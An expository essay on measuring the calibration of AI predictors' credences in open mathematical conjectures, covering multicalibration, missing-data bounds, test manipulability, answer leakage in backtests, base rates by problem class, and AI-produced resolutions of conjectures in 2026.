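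Multicalibration is feasible however complicated the truth is. If a circuit of size $s$ can test membership in each group, and every group contains at least a share $\gamma$ of the population, then some circuit of size on the order of $s/(\alpha^4\gamma)$ computes a multicalibrated predictor. One can learn such a predictor from examples with known outcomes. The paper's first bound on the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but with the sixth power of $1/\alpha$ and of $1/\gamma$. A later bound in the paper improves on this.

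Checking a finished predictor takes less data than training one. By Hoeffding's inequality, an evaluator needs about 530 independent resolved claims per group to estimate the average bias in each of 1,000 groups to within 0.1, with 95% confidence that all the estimates are that accurate. The same claim can count towards several groups.

Requiring a fast membership test also protects predictors from unfair complaints. Once the outcomes are known, an auditor can always find a set of cases on which the predictor did badly. To separate the predictor's faults from chance, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues hold it responsible only for groups that somebody could have identified efficiently beforehand. Conjectures that later turned out to be false are not such a group, and any predictor short of omniscience would give them too much credence.

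Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, recast this as a game against a tester. Draw a claim $x$ at random. The tester $A$ receives $x$ together with either its real truth value $y$ or a simulated value $\tilde y$, which is 1 with probability equal to the predictor's credence. The predictor passes if, for every tester in the chosen class,

$$\big|\Pr[A(x,y)=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde y)=1]\big|\le\varepsilon .$$

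The real outcomes may be determined, as they are in mathematics. Suppose half of the claims are true and half are false, and no efficient observer can tell them apart better than by guessing. A credence of 1/2 in each claim then passes every efficient test, and no one with limited computing power can do better. In this sense, the right probability for a settled fact can be something other than 0 or 1, and defining it doesn't require a limit over infinitely many days.

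How hard the test is to pass depends on what the tester can access. Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access. At the first, the tester sees only the claims and their outcomes. At the second, it also sees the predictor's credences in those claims. At the third, it can query the predictor about any other claims, and at the fourth, it can read the predictor's code. Testing at the second level is equivalent to multicalibration, for closely related classes of testers and groups. Testers at the third level are much more powerful because they can check the predictor's answer to a hard question against its answers to easier questions on which the hard one depends, even if they couldn't solve the hard question alone. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least be able to query a predictor. For conjectures, this would mean asking about special cases, consequences and negations.

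Under a plausible assumption about how hard it is to count cliques (groups of mutually connected points in a network), in some cases every predictor fails against testers of comparable speed that can question it freely. Failing such a test therefore doesn't always show that a better predictor was achievable. The authors also acknowledge that a predictor may satisfy every efficient tester and still be far from the truth about individual cases.

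All these results assume that the tester sees outcomes for claims drawn from the population that matters, and for conjectures this is the assumption most likely to fail. A predictor could have excellent credences in every recognisable group of claims with short proofs or refutations, and assign 0.99 to everything else. A tester who samples resolved claims would rarely see those 0.99s. A tester who could ask the predictor about any claim would find them at once, but would have no truth values to compare them with.

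## What a score on resolved claims proves about unresolved ones

The unresolved claims whose credences somebody wants to trust are the *target claims*. The resolved claims on which an evaluator scores the predictor instead are the *reference class*. The inference from one to the other runs as follows:

1. Among the resolved claims with a credence of $p$, the share of true ones is $p$.
2. Among the target claims with a credence of $p$, the share of true ones is the same as among the resolved claims with that credence.
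3. So among the target claims with a credence of $p$, the share of true ones is $p$.

Premise 2 assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the scored claims and the target claims are alike enough for frequencies in one set to hold in the other. The target claims could still be harder and more often false, provided that the predictor gives them suitably lower credences. But it can do that only if it judges harder claims well, which is what the evaluator was trying to find out.

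Given premise 1, premise 2 is equivalent to the conclusion. If 80% of the resolved claims assigned 80% probability are true, then saying that the target claims assigned 80% are true equally often is the same as saying that the predictor is calibrated on them. The score supports only premise 1, so the evidence for premise 2 has to come from elsewhere.

Risk analysts have relied on this kind of inference for decades. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) describes a method in which experts answer "seed" questions with known answers alongside the questions of interest. Experts who do well on the seed questions get more weight on the others. In most studies, nobody learns the answers to the questions of interest in time to check the method, so researchers have used some seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. In one such analysis of 62 studies,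 performance weights beat equal weights in 45. This is decent evidence that skill carries over from one seed question to another, but much weaker evidence that it carries over to the questions of interest, because the analysts chose the seed questions for having answers.

### Worst-case bounds

Suppose a predictor gives 80% to 1,000 claims. A hundred of them resolve, and 80 of those are true, so the predictor looks perfectly calibrated. Without premise 2, the other 900 claims could all be false or all be true. The share of true claims among the 1,000 could then be anything from 8% to 98%. In general, if a share $r$ of the claims resolves and a share $s$ of those is true,

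$$rs \;\le\; \text{share true among all claims} \;\le\; rs + (1-r).$$

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives the same bound for surveys with missing answers. Its width is $1-r$, the share of claims that have not resolved. For the 900 unresolved claims alone, the range is 0% to 100%, so the perfect score on the resolved claims does not narrow it.

Collecting more claims of the same kind reduces sampling error, but not the uncertainty about what the missing answers would have been. If 10,000 out of 100,000 claims resolve and 8,000 of those are true, the range is still 8% to 98%. It narrows only if a larger share of the claims resolves, and AI systems have recently made that more feasible. At the 30% resolution rate in Adamczewski's tests, the range would still be 70 percentage points wide.

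The statistician William Cochran considered bounds of this type for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often very conservative, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). Manski thinks researchers should report a wide range if that is all they can credibly infer. Under what he calls the law of decreasing credibility, stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. An evaluator can add assumptions one at a time and see what each contributes.

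### Assumptions that narrow the range

Sometimes it is clear whether true or false claims are easier to resolve. One counterexample refutes a claim that every number has some property, while a proof may need a new idea. If false claims are at least as likely to resolve as true ones, they make up at least as large a share of the resolved claims as of all 1,000, so at least 80% of the 1,000 must be true. A single example proves a claim that some number has a property, so for these claims the true ones may be more likely to resolve, in which case at most 80% are true.

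An evaluator who doesn't know the direction may still be willing to limit the size of the effect. Let $\lambda$ be the chance that a true claim resolves divided by the chance that a false one does. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{true}\mid\text{resolved})}{\Pr(\text{false}\mid\text{resolved})} \;=\; \lambda\cdot\frac{\Pr(\text{true})}{\Pr(\text{false})}.$$

In the example, the left side is 80/20 = 4. If $\lambda$ is between 1/2 and 2, the odds of truth among all the claims are between 2 and 8, so between 67% and 89% of them are true.

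| Assumption about resolution | Share true among all 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
| None | 8% to 98% |
| False claims at least as likely to resolve as true ones | 80% to 98% |
| Neither more than five times as likely as the other | 44% to 95% |
| Neither more than twice as likely as the other | 67% to 89% |
| Both equally likely | 80% |

Random assignment can narrow the range without any assumption about $\lambda$. Manski describes how to combine the bounds from several groups that have the same average outcome, by keeping only the values that lie within every group's bounds. For conjectures, an evaluator could split the 1,000 claims into two random halves and have one team try to refute the claims in the first half while another tries to prove those in the second. If the first team refutes 15% of its claims, at most 85% are true. If the second team proves 55% of its claims, at least 55% are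 true. Because the split was random, both limits apply to the whole set, apart from sampling error. To get a narrow range, the teams have to resolve a large share of the claims they attempt.

### Weighting by the chance of resolution

Most applied work makes a stronger assumption, that outcomes are *missing at random*. For conjectures, this means that among claims with the same observed features, such as field, length and age, true and false claims are equally likely to resolve. *Oracle, Multiple Robust and Multipurpose Calibration in a Missing Response Problem* (2014) states it as

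$$\Pr(R=1\mid Y,X)=\Pr(R=1\mid X)=\pi(X),$$

where $R$ is 1 for a resolved claim, $Y$ is the truth value and $X$ stands for the features. One can then correct for uneven resolution by *inverse-probability weighting*. Each resolved claim counts $1/\pi(X)$ times, so that it also represents the similar claims that did not resolve:

$$\text{estimated share true} \;=\; \frac1N\sum_{i\,:\,R_i=1}\frac{y_i}{\pi(x_i)}.$$

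Suppose the only relevant feature is whether a claim has a short statement or a long one, and that the 1,000 claims given 80% divide like this:

| Statement | Claims | Resolved | True among resolved | Weight | Estimated true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 200 | 80 | 72 | 2.5 | 180 |
| Long | 800 | 20 | 8 | 40 | 320 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | | 500 |

The unweighted score is perfect, but by the weighted estimate only half of the claims are true. Similar weights can correct other scores. *ICYM2I* (2025) notes that a model's performance on observed cases is a biased estimate of its performance on all cases, and points to weighted versions of the Brier score and AUROC. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) uses weighted outcomes to draw whole calibration curves.

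The correction makes the estimate much less precise. Each resolved long statement represents 40 claims, so if two of the twenty had turned out differently, the estimate would have moved by eight percentage points. These hundred claims have an effective sample size of 31 by the usual formula for weighted samples, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$.

The assumption is also doubtful. Manski considers it rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment with no dropouts. Assigning conjectures to provers at random would not be enough, because some attempts fail and the truth values of those conjectures stay missing. A counterexample can settle a universal claim only if the claim is false, so it is hard to think of features that would make a claim's truth irrelevant to its chance of resolution.

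For claims with almost no chance of resolving, the method's estimates are right on average but individually useless, even if the assumption is correct. Suppose each of the 800 long statements had a 1 in 10,000 chance of resolving. The probability that none of them resolves is then 92%. In that case, the formula would count only the 180 short statements and put the share of true claims at 18%, as if every long statement were false. If one long statement did resolve and was true, it would get a weight of 10,000, and the estimated share would exceed 1,000%.

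Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 1,000 keeps the estimate below 100%. But if no long statement resolves, the result is 90%, which is just the figure for short statements. Independent sentences have zero chance of being resolved from the axioms, so their weight is undefined. The data then support only a range of 18% to 98%, which combines the 90% for short statements with a worst-case bound for long ones. How much this affects real conjectures depends on which ones mathematicians resolve, which the next section covers.

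### How many resolved claims a test needs

Even if exchangeability holds, sampling error remains. With 80 true claims out of 100, the 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points. Credences near certainty are hard to check because errors are rare. If a predictor's error rate is $e$, the chance that it makes no errors on $n$ independent claims is $(1-e)^n$. This drops below 5% when $e$ exceeds about $3/n$, because $\ln 20 \approx 3$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this $3/n$ rule, for $n$ above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

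A predictor that makes no errors on 30 claims could still have an error rate of about 10%. It takes about 300 claims without an error to support a credence of 99%, and about 3,000 to support 99.9%.

Requiring a flawless record would be a bad test. A perfectly calibrated predictor makes three errors on average in 300 claims to which it assigns 99% probability, and has only a 5% chance of making none. If it makes exactly three, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 2.6%.

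It is better to decide in advance which fault the test should detect. If an evaluator rejects any predictor with seven or more errors in 300 claims, a calibrated predictor has about a 3% chance of failing, and one with a true error rate of 3% has about an 80% chance. Detecting an error rate of 2% about as reliably takes around 1,000 claims.

These numbers apply to a single level of credence, and to independent claims. If claims come in groups of ten that are true or false together, 3,000 of them provide only as much information as 300 independent ones. In practice, samples are often far smaller. An expert whose 90% intervals contain the right answer only 60% of the time is severely overconfident, but Cooke calculates that the usual significance test detects this 36% of the time with five seed questions and 54% of the time with ten.

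### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Philip Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent, and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. This holds for any infinite subset of the forecasts, as long as each forecast is chosen before its outcome is known. A set of resolved conjectures doesn't meet this condition, because a conjecture enters the set only after somebody has settled it, and whether anyone could settle it may depend on whether it was true.

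The theorem also requires feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that a forecaster who gets no feedback expects to be calibrated on an exchangeable set of events only if the events seem independent to the forecaster. A language model that assigns credences to a list of conjectures all at once gets no feedback, and the conjectures may depend on common assumptions. Its credences can therefore be reasonable even if they are poorly calibrated on that list.

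A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the claim it is forecasting. In Dawid's paper, a forecaster who has seen $r$ true outcomes in $n$ trials gives the next one a probability of $(r+1)/(n+2)$ of being true. After 79 true conjectures out of 98, this forecaster would give the next one 80% without reading it. If the share of true conjectures approaches a limit, the forecasts become calibrated.

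In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) showed that a forecaster who picks forecasts partly at random can become calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes, even if the share of events that happen never converges. If the forecaster doesn't randomize, an opponent can prevent calibration by making the event happen whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and stopping it otherwise.

One proof of this treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the outcomes to make the calibration error large. If the opponent had to reveal the probabilities behind each choice first, the forecaster could report them, rounded to a grid, and be nearly calibrated. By the minimax theorem, it makes no difference who commits first if both players may randomise. So the forecaster has a random strategy that works just as well without knowing anything about the opponent's choices. Gupta and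 Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that the error rate achieved by earlier strategies, of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ forecasts, cannot be improved in general.

A better test doesn't solve the problem. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that for any test that correct forecasts are likely to pass, an ignorant forecaster can produce forecasts that are likely to pass on any sequence of outcomes. *Calibration*, a survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), explains what this result assumes. The test must reach a verdict after finitely many forecasts, and correct forecasts must be likely to pass whatever process generates the outcomes. The forecaster must also know the test, but secretly picking one of several good tests at random doesn't prevent an ignorant forecaster from passing, because the random mixture is itself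 a good test. Shmaya later extended the result to essentially all tests based only on the forecasts and the observed outcomes, even with infinitely many of both.

*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a contract in which a buyer pays an expert a fee for forecasts but imposes a larger fine if the forecasts fail a test. The fine is supposed to deter experts who know nothing, but one who can be confident of passing will accept the contract anyway.

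Strategies that work without knowledge of the claims need feedback, so they are less of a threat to a test that collects all credences before revealing any answers. If the claims could all be true or all be false, no method of choosing credences in advance is calibrated in both cases. A forecaster who knows the base rate can still pass by giving it as the credence for every claim. Forecasters can also learn such frequencies by training on conjectures that have already resolved.

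Dependence on feedback is also the main reason to worry about the target claims. The forecaster that uses $(r+1)/(n+2)$ stays calibrated by correcting itself whenever a claim resolves. If only 30% of the target claims are true, it will still give them 80%, because it will have no resolutions from them to correct it.

### Tests that ignorance does not pass

Some tests avoid these results by using more than the forecasts and outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni construct one that examines the forecaster's whole theory, including what it would have predicted after outcomes that did not occur. Every random method for producing theories fails this test on some sequences of outcomes. However, they do not claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail, and a version of the test that must reject bad theories in finite time may take extremely long to do so.

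The inference from resolved to unresolved claims needs exchangeability, which means that the order of the outcomes makes no difference to their probabilities. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) showed in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* that even when everyone knows this condition holds, an ignorant expert can pass any finite test that an informed expert is likely to pass. With infinitely many outcomes, there is a test that the ignorant expert can't be confident of passing, but no evaluator will ever have that much data.

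Comparing several forecasters is more practical. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a test by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart that checks whether each forecaster is calibrated given what the others predicted. Ignorant forecasters can't be sure of passing if one of the others knows the true probabilities. If none of them does, they may all be able to pass a comparative test, according to other work in the survey. Proper scores such as the Brier score are also good for comparing forecasters, but they can't validate a single one. Whether a Brier score of 0.165 is good depends on the best score achievable on those claims, which the evaluator doesn't know.

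Limits on computation offer the way around Sandroni's theorem that best suits mathematics. The theorem guarantees that a passing strategy exists, but running it may take an enormous amount of computation. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a fast test in which the outcomes encode a number followed by its factors. A forecaster fails if it doesn't give the correct factors high probability. A forecaster that doesn't know how the outcomes arise can be sure of passing only if it can factor large numbers, which probably no efficient algorithm for ordinary computers can do. The evaluator doesn't need to factor anything, because it can create the number by multiplying large primes it already knows.

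## Testing on open problems that were later resolved

The closest substitute for scoring credences in open conjectures is scoring credences in conjectures that were later resolved. In a *backtest*, the evaluator takes a model whose training data stops at a known date and asks it about conjectures that were resolved after that date. In a *registered forecast*, the evaluator records a model's credences in conjectures that are open today, locks the list, and scores it as the conjectures are resolved.

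A backtest gives a score the same day, but the score is valid only if the answers haven't already reached the model. A registered forecast mostly avoids that problem, but the evaluator has to wait for resolutions, and until recently the wait was too long to be practical. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* tracked conjectures listed on Wikipedia and estimated a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, about seven of 100 registered conjectures would be resolved in a decade.

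### How answers leak

A backtest depends on knowing when each conjecture was first resolved, and public records can be years late. Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 of them changed from open to solved, but according to Quanta Magazine (2026), mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier. An evaluator who used the date of the status change would test the model on some theorems from its training data. Adamczewski suggests dropping every conjecture resolved before a model's training cutoff, which works only if the evaluator knows the date of the first proof.

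Models can also find existing resolutions through search tools. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models 200 conjectures from recent papers and asked for a proof or a counterexample. In the first round, the models could search the web and made a median of 40 queries per conjecture. Nine of the proofs concerned conjectures that a later preprint had already settled, even though two rounds of filtering were meant to remove conjectures that were no longer open. Only three of those nine proofs contained an independent argument.

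Turning search off keeps a model from finding later answers, but it also takes away the literature that a human expert would consult. Adamczewski tried a compromise, an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Models with the library resolved no more conjectures than models without it, but the library is attractive for a backtest because it can't contain later answers.

The wording of a question can also reveal the answer. An evaluator who writes questions from the papers that resolved the conjectures will tend to state the version that turned out true, so a refuted conjecture appears as its negation. A model could then score well by agreeing with everything. The Lean formalization of the OEIS conjectures avoids this by stating each problem as an equivalence between the conjecture and a truth value, which the AI system has to fill in.

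Even if the questions are worded neutrally, revealing that all of them have been resolved gives the model evidence about the answers. *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, by Hemaspaandra and Gasarch, includes a poll that measures this effect in people. It concerned P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Gasarch asked people who believed that P ≠ NP to imagine three trusted experts announcing that someone had resolved the question, without saying which way. Of 89 respondents, 17 switched to P = NP. Switching was reasonable, because a fast algorithm could be found any day, while a proof that none exists seems far off. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow replied that his answer depended on who the experts were. An announcement by complexity theorists would mean that P ≠ NP had been proved, but one by three experts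 on algorithms would be "a different story".

If a test reveals that its conjectures have been resolved, the predictor's credence in each one is conditional on that fact and may differ from the credence it would give an open conjecture. Mixing in conjectures that are still open, without marking them, removes most of the hint that a given conjecture has been resolved.

Registered forecasts also have a leakage problem, though a smaller one, because news of a proof can spread before it is published. OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games conjecture, a central claim about the hardness of approximation, on 6 October 2026. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the problem, was already getting messages about a rumoured proof on 11 September. A model with web access that registered its credence between those dates could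 have picked up the rumour.

### The supply of resolved problems in 2026

The October release was the largest single addition to the stock of resolved problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had posed to an internal model. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

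The count of 372 is too high for scoring credences. The model fully solved 63% of these problems, or about 234, which is about 6% of the problems posed. It settled special cases in another 27%, but proving a special case leaves the general conjecture open.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the preceding six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. If the pace continued, the half-life of a much-discussed conjecture would be about eleven months. The pace probably won't stay constant, because the problems easiest for current methods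 get solved first, but forecasters no longer have to wait a whole career for a registered forecast to resolve.

Minor conjectures cost even less to resolve. OEIS Open began with a pool of 2,649. A Gemini model picked 500 of them, the researchers dropped eight for technical reasons, and language models resolved 147 of the remaining 492. An earlier and much more elaborate system had resolved 44 of the same 492. In Adamczewski's runs, a successful attempt by the best model on the full set cost ten dollars on average, and a tenfold increase in spending raised the share resolved by around ten percentage points. An evaluator can therefore get a larger reference class by spending more, but the cost rises steeply.

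### When a proof counts

Within days of OpenAI's release, three of the proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier research. If a repaired proof establishes the same statement, the scorer should keep the recorded truth value. If a proof is withdrawn, the scorer should mark the conjecture as unresolved again rather than false, because a failed proof of a claim is hardly evidence against it.

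Withdrawing one proof can reopen other problems whose solutions depend on it. The release contains a proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, and this proof depends on two other new results from the same release. If the proof of either failed, this conjecture would be open again too.

Machine-checked proofs are much safer. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Lean certifies the formal statement, so somebody must still compare that statement with the conjecture. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) shows what this involves. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from clauses of three variables can be made true. According to ETH, there is a constant $c>0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ on formulas with $n$ variables. In late October OpenAI refuted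 it with an algorithm whose running time Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives as

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\;2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)},$$

where $m$ is the number of clauses. The exponent grows more slowly than $cn$ for every positive $c$, so ETH is false. The Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, because the weaker bound is still below $2^{cn}$ for every $c$. ETH can go into a score as false whether or not the stronger bound holds. Anthropic published its own refutation the same week, and a month later Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, could report a simpler one.

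The choice of checker can also change the count slightly. Adamczewski ran a second program on all the OEIS submissions of Claude Opus 4.8, the model that produced the 147 resolutions. The second program rejected the solutions to five conjectures with defective formal statements and accepted two proofs that the first had rejected only because it ran out of resources, so the total fell from 147 to 144. Epoch AI also runs a benchmark of open problems with automatic verifiers, but it adds a solution to its headline figure only after a mathematician has confirmed it (*About FrontierMath*, 2026).

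These margins hardly affect a test of middling credences, but they determine the result when credences are near certainty. If 1% of the recorded truth values are wrong, a perfectly calibrated predictor that assigns 99.9% to a large set of claims will appear to be wrong about 1.1% of the time, eleven times the expected rate of 0.1%. An evaluator testing such credences should use only machine-checked resolutions whose formal statements someone has compared with the original problems.

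### Base rates depend on the class

Jenne and colleagues randomly selected their 200 conjectures from mathematics papers posted since February 2026, one per paper. The models made up to three attempts at each conjecture, and later attempts used stronger systems and notes from earlier ones. They proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and left 75 conjectures unresolved. New instances of the same models then reviewed the results and accepted 84% of them. No human expert checked the results, and the reviewing models may miss errors that they would also make themselves. If all the proposed proofs and counterexamples are correct, 44% of the resolved conjectures were true.

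The figures for better-known problems look very different.

| Class of problems | What is counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New conjectures from papers (Jenne and colleagues) | counterexamples among 125 proposed resolutions | 56% |
| Conjectures on integer sequences (Adamczewski) | disproofs among the 22 resolutions that cost at least $30 | 27% |
| OpenAI's October release (Leech and colleagues) | counterexamples among 372 results | 21% |
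| 300 most-discussed problems, AI results (djbinder) | counterexamples | about 20% |
| 300 most-discussed problems, human results of the past decade (djbinder) | counterexamples | about 25% |

Subtracting the last three shares from 100% doesn't give the share of true conjectures, because some conjectures are refuted without a counterexample. A counterexample can refute only a universal claim, so refuting a claim that some object has a property takes a general proof that no such object exists. Even a universal claim can be refuted without exhibiting a counterexample, as Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele showed in 1985 when they disproved the Mertens conjecture, a bound on a sum over the whole numbers that had held in every computed case. Leech and colleagues count general disproofs together with general proofs in the other 79%.

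A counterexample can also settle an open problem without showing anyone's conjecture to be false, because for many open problems nobody had conjectured an answer, or most experts expected the answer to be no. A refutation of ETH could be classified either way, since the new algorithm would be a counterexample to the claim that every algorithm is slow, but also a general theorem about 3-SAT. A scorer needs the truth value of each statement in the wording that the predictor saw, which counts of counterexamples don't provide.

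Even with this uncertainty, the differences are large enough to change what one should believe about a new conjecture. Someone who knew only that a conjecture came from a recent paper and had been resolved might start from a credence of 44%. For one of the more resource-intensive sequence conjectures, they might start from 73%. A predictor that gave 80% to everything would be overconfident by 36 percentage points on the conjectures from recent papers and by seven on the sequence conjectures. Whether it passed a calibration test would depend mostly on which set the evaluator picked.

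A conjecture in an alignment paper could plausibly belong to either class. If the authors introduced it last month to complete an argument, it has had about as much scrutiny as the conjectures in the random sample. If it is a hardness assumption that cryptographers have attacked for thirty years, it is more like the famous problems. The base rate for the chosen class gives a starting credence, which a good predictor should adjust after reading the claim. Choosing the class takes judgement, because scores on the two sets don't show which one the claim belongs with.

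### Misstated conjectures

Some of the counterexamples in the random sample refute only a slip in the wording. They include the trivial group, which has a single element, for a conjecture in number theory, and a graph with a single vertex, which one model called a "literal counterexample". Several responses also listed small changes that would rescue the conjecture. Jenne and colleagues had a model judge whether the conjecture's authors had plausibly meant to exclude each counterexample, and it judged that they had for a significant portion of those from the first two attempts. In one case, it attributed the failure to a missing geometric hypothesis and judged that the intended conjecture was not threatened.

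The solver had been instructed to read each conjecture as its authors intended, so the problem isn't just that the prompt invited overly literal readings. Conjectures in papers rely on assumptions stated pages earlier, or never stated because everyone in the subfield knows them. The researchers tried to extract self-contained versions automatically, but model reviewers often judged the extracted context insufficient.

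If half of the 70 counterexamples depend on slips and the intended conjectures behind them remain open, there would be 55 proofs and 35 real refutations. The base rate of true claims among the resolved ones would then rise from 44% to 61%. A predictor that answers for the intended conjecture would look overconfident when scored on the literal one, so the evaluator has to tell it which version will be scored.

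Adamczewski expects some of the OEIS conjectures to be misstated as well, and suspects that misstated conjectures are easier to resolve than correctly stated ones. Misstatements should be less common in conjectures about integer sequences, because these mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations. Several of them, however, combine two claims. In 2015 Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured that every number above 2 can be written in a certain form, and that only a few listed numbers have exactly one such representation. A model refuted the conjecture by showing that 51,156 also has exactly one. This does not affect the more interesting claim, that every number above 2 has at least one representation.

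### Selection by solvability

The claims that get resolved are the ones that are easier to resolve, and this *selection by solvability* takes a different form in each set. In the random sample, one can partly watch it happen:

| Attempt | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples | Proofs | Share true among those resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 49 | 33 | 40% |
| 2 | 118 | 15 | 11 | 42% |
| 3 | 92 | 6 | 11 | 65% |

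The easy resolutions were mostly refutations. A reviewing model classed about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two attempts as off-the-shelf, meaning that a specialist would routinely try them. These had run out by the third attempt, in which proofs outnumbered counterexamples. If true conjectures generally take longer to resolve, the 75 that remain open should be true more often than the resolved ones. If they are true at the rate found in the third attempt, 52% of all 200 conjectures are true, compared with 44% of those resolved. This is a rough guess because the third attempt produced only 17 resolutions, used a stronger model, and might differ from the earlier ones by chance. Without an assumption about the open conjectures, the share of true conjectures among the 200 could be anywhere from 27.5% to 65%, even if every proposed resolution is correct.

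The sequence conjectures had already been filtered in this way. People who propose them usually compute many terms first, so the counterexamples that remain tend to be large. The first known counterexample to one of Sun's conjectures from 2013 is 550,172, and the first to another from 2016 is 69,383. The Gemini model that chose the 500 candidates added a second filter, because it was instructed to leave out famous problems and prefer good candidates for automated proof. A high score on this set would therefore be evidence about a predictor's performance on obscure conjectures that a model had selected as suitable for automated proof.

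Selection is most extreme in benchmarks that accept only a constructed object as a solution. Adamczewski points out that Epoch AI's collection of open problems works this way. A verifier can confirm that a proposed object has the required properties, but no submission can show that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of its problems are unsolvable in this sense. Because the benchmark can only resolve existence claims that are true, a predictor that gave 99% to every existence claim in the benchmark would get an excellent score, even though up to 40% of its credences could be badly wrong.

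OpenAI's release leaves more than 90% of the problems posed without a full solution, so even an exact score on the solved ones barely constrains the score on the rest. Ranking conjectures by number of mentions may also favour true ones. Mathematicians write "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" in many papers because they believe it, and those papers raise its rank.

AI solvers introduce a bias that human mathematicians did not. A model that can prove a conjecture can probably also predict well whether it is true, and so can other models with similar training. If the solver and the predictor are closely related, the resolved conjectures will be the ones the predictor judges best. Its credences on those could be excellent even if its credences on conjectures that neither model can prove were just guesses. A partial remedy is to score the predictor separately on conjectures that only a human or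 a different kind of solver resolved.

### How well have experts judged open problems?

Human experts offer a standard of comparison, but few of them have ever written down a probability. The best-documented opinions are Gasarch's three polls on P versus NP. *Guess Which Way?* (2024) concludes from them that confidence in P ≠ NP has grown, since the share of respondents choosing it went from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Most of the growth disappears if one counts only respondents who chose a side:

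| Poll | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Share for P ≠ NP among those choosing a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 88% |

The main change over the years was in people's willingness to pick a side. In 2002, 22 people answered that they didn't know. In 2019 nobody gave that answer, though Gasarch suspects that the online form he used that year may have discouraged it.

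A share of votes also differs from a credence. If all 124 respondents had been 60% sure that P ≠ NP, the poll would have shown 100% support for P ≠ NP. The 2019 figure rises to 99% among those who had thought hard about the problem, but Gasarch notes in his summary for Computational Complexity (2019) that he himself judged who belonged to this group. P versus NP is still open, so nobody can yet say whether the majority was right.

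Forecasts of *when* P versus NP will be resolved are easier to check. In the 2002 poll, 17 respondents expected a resolution before 2020, and all of them were wrong. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019) describes a *New Scientist* article that extrapolated from a small set of solved conjectures to a roughly 50% chance of resolution by 2024. The deadline passed without a resolution, so a 50% forecast receives a Brier penalty of 0.25, the same as if the problem had been resolved in time.

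The results of autumn 2026 let us compare opinions on several other problems with the answers. *Our Thoughts on P=NP* (2020) describes two conjectures that go beyond P ≠ NP, ETH and the Unique Games conjecture, as having become "less clear". The Unique Games conjecture says, roughly, that a certain problem of satisfying many constraints at once is extremely hard even to approximate poorly. It would explain why the best known approximation methods for many problems can't be improved. Experts disagreed about it for more than twenty years. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz never doubted it, even while many of her colleagues did. The conjecture is now a theorem, with a proof in Lean. ETH is false, although researchers had used it since 1999 to derive many other hardness results.

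Aaronson also describes the prevailing view of two other problems in the October release. One is whether randomness lets a computer with very little memory solve more problems (L = BPL is the claim that it doesn't). The other, which Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, is whether a quantum computer can carry out any quantum operation efficiently, given access to a suitable classical source of answers.

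| Problem | Expert opinion beforehand | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| L = BPL | never in serious doubt | true |
| Unique Games conjecture | divided | true |
| Exponential time hypothesis | widely used, "less clear" by 2020 | false |
| Unitary synthesis | most expected the answer no | yes |

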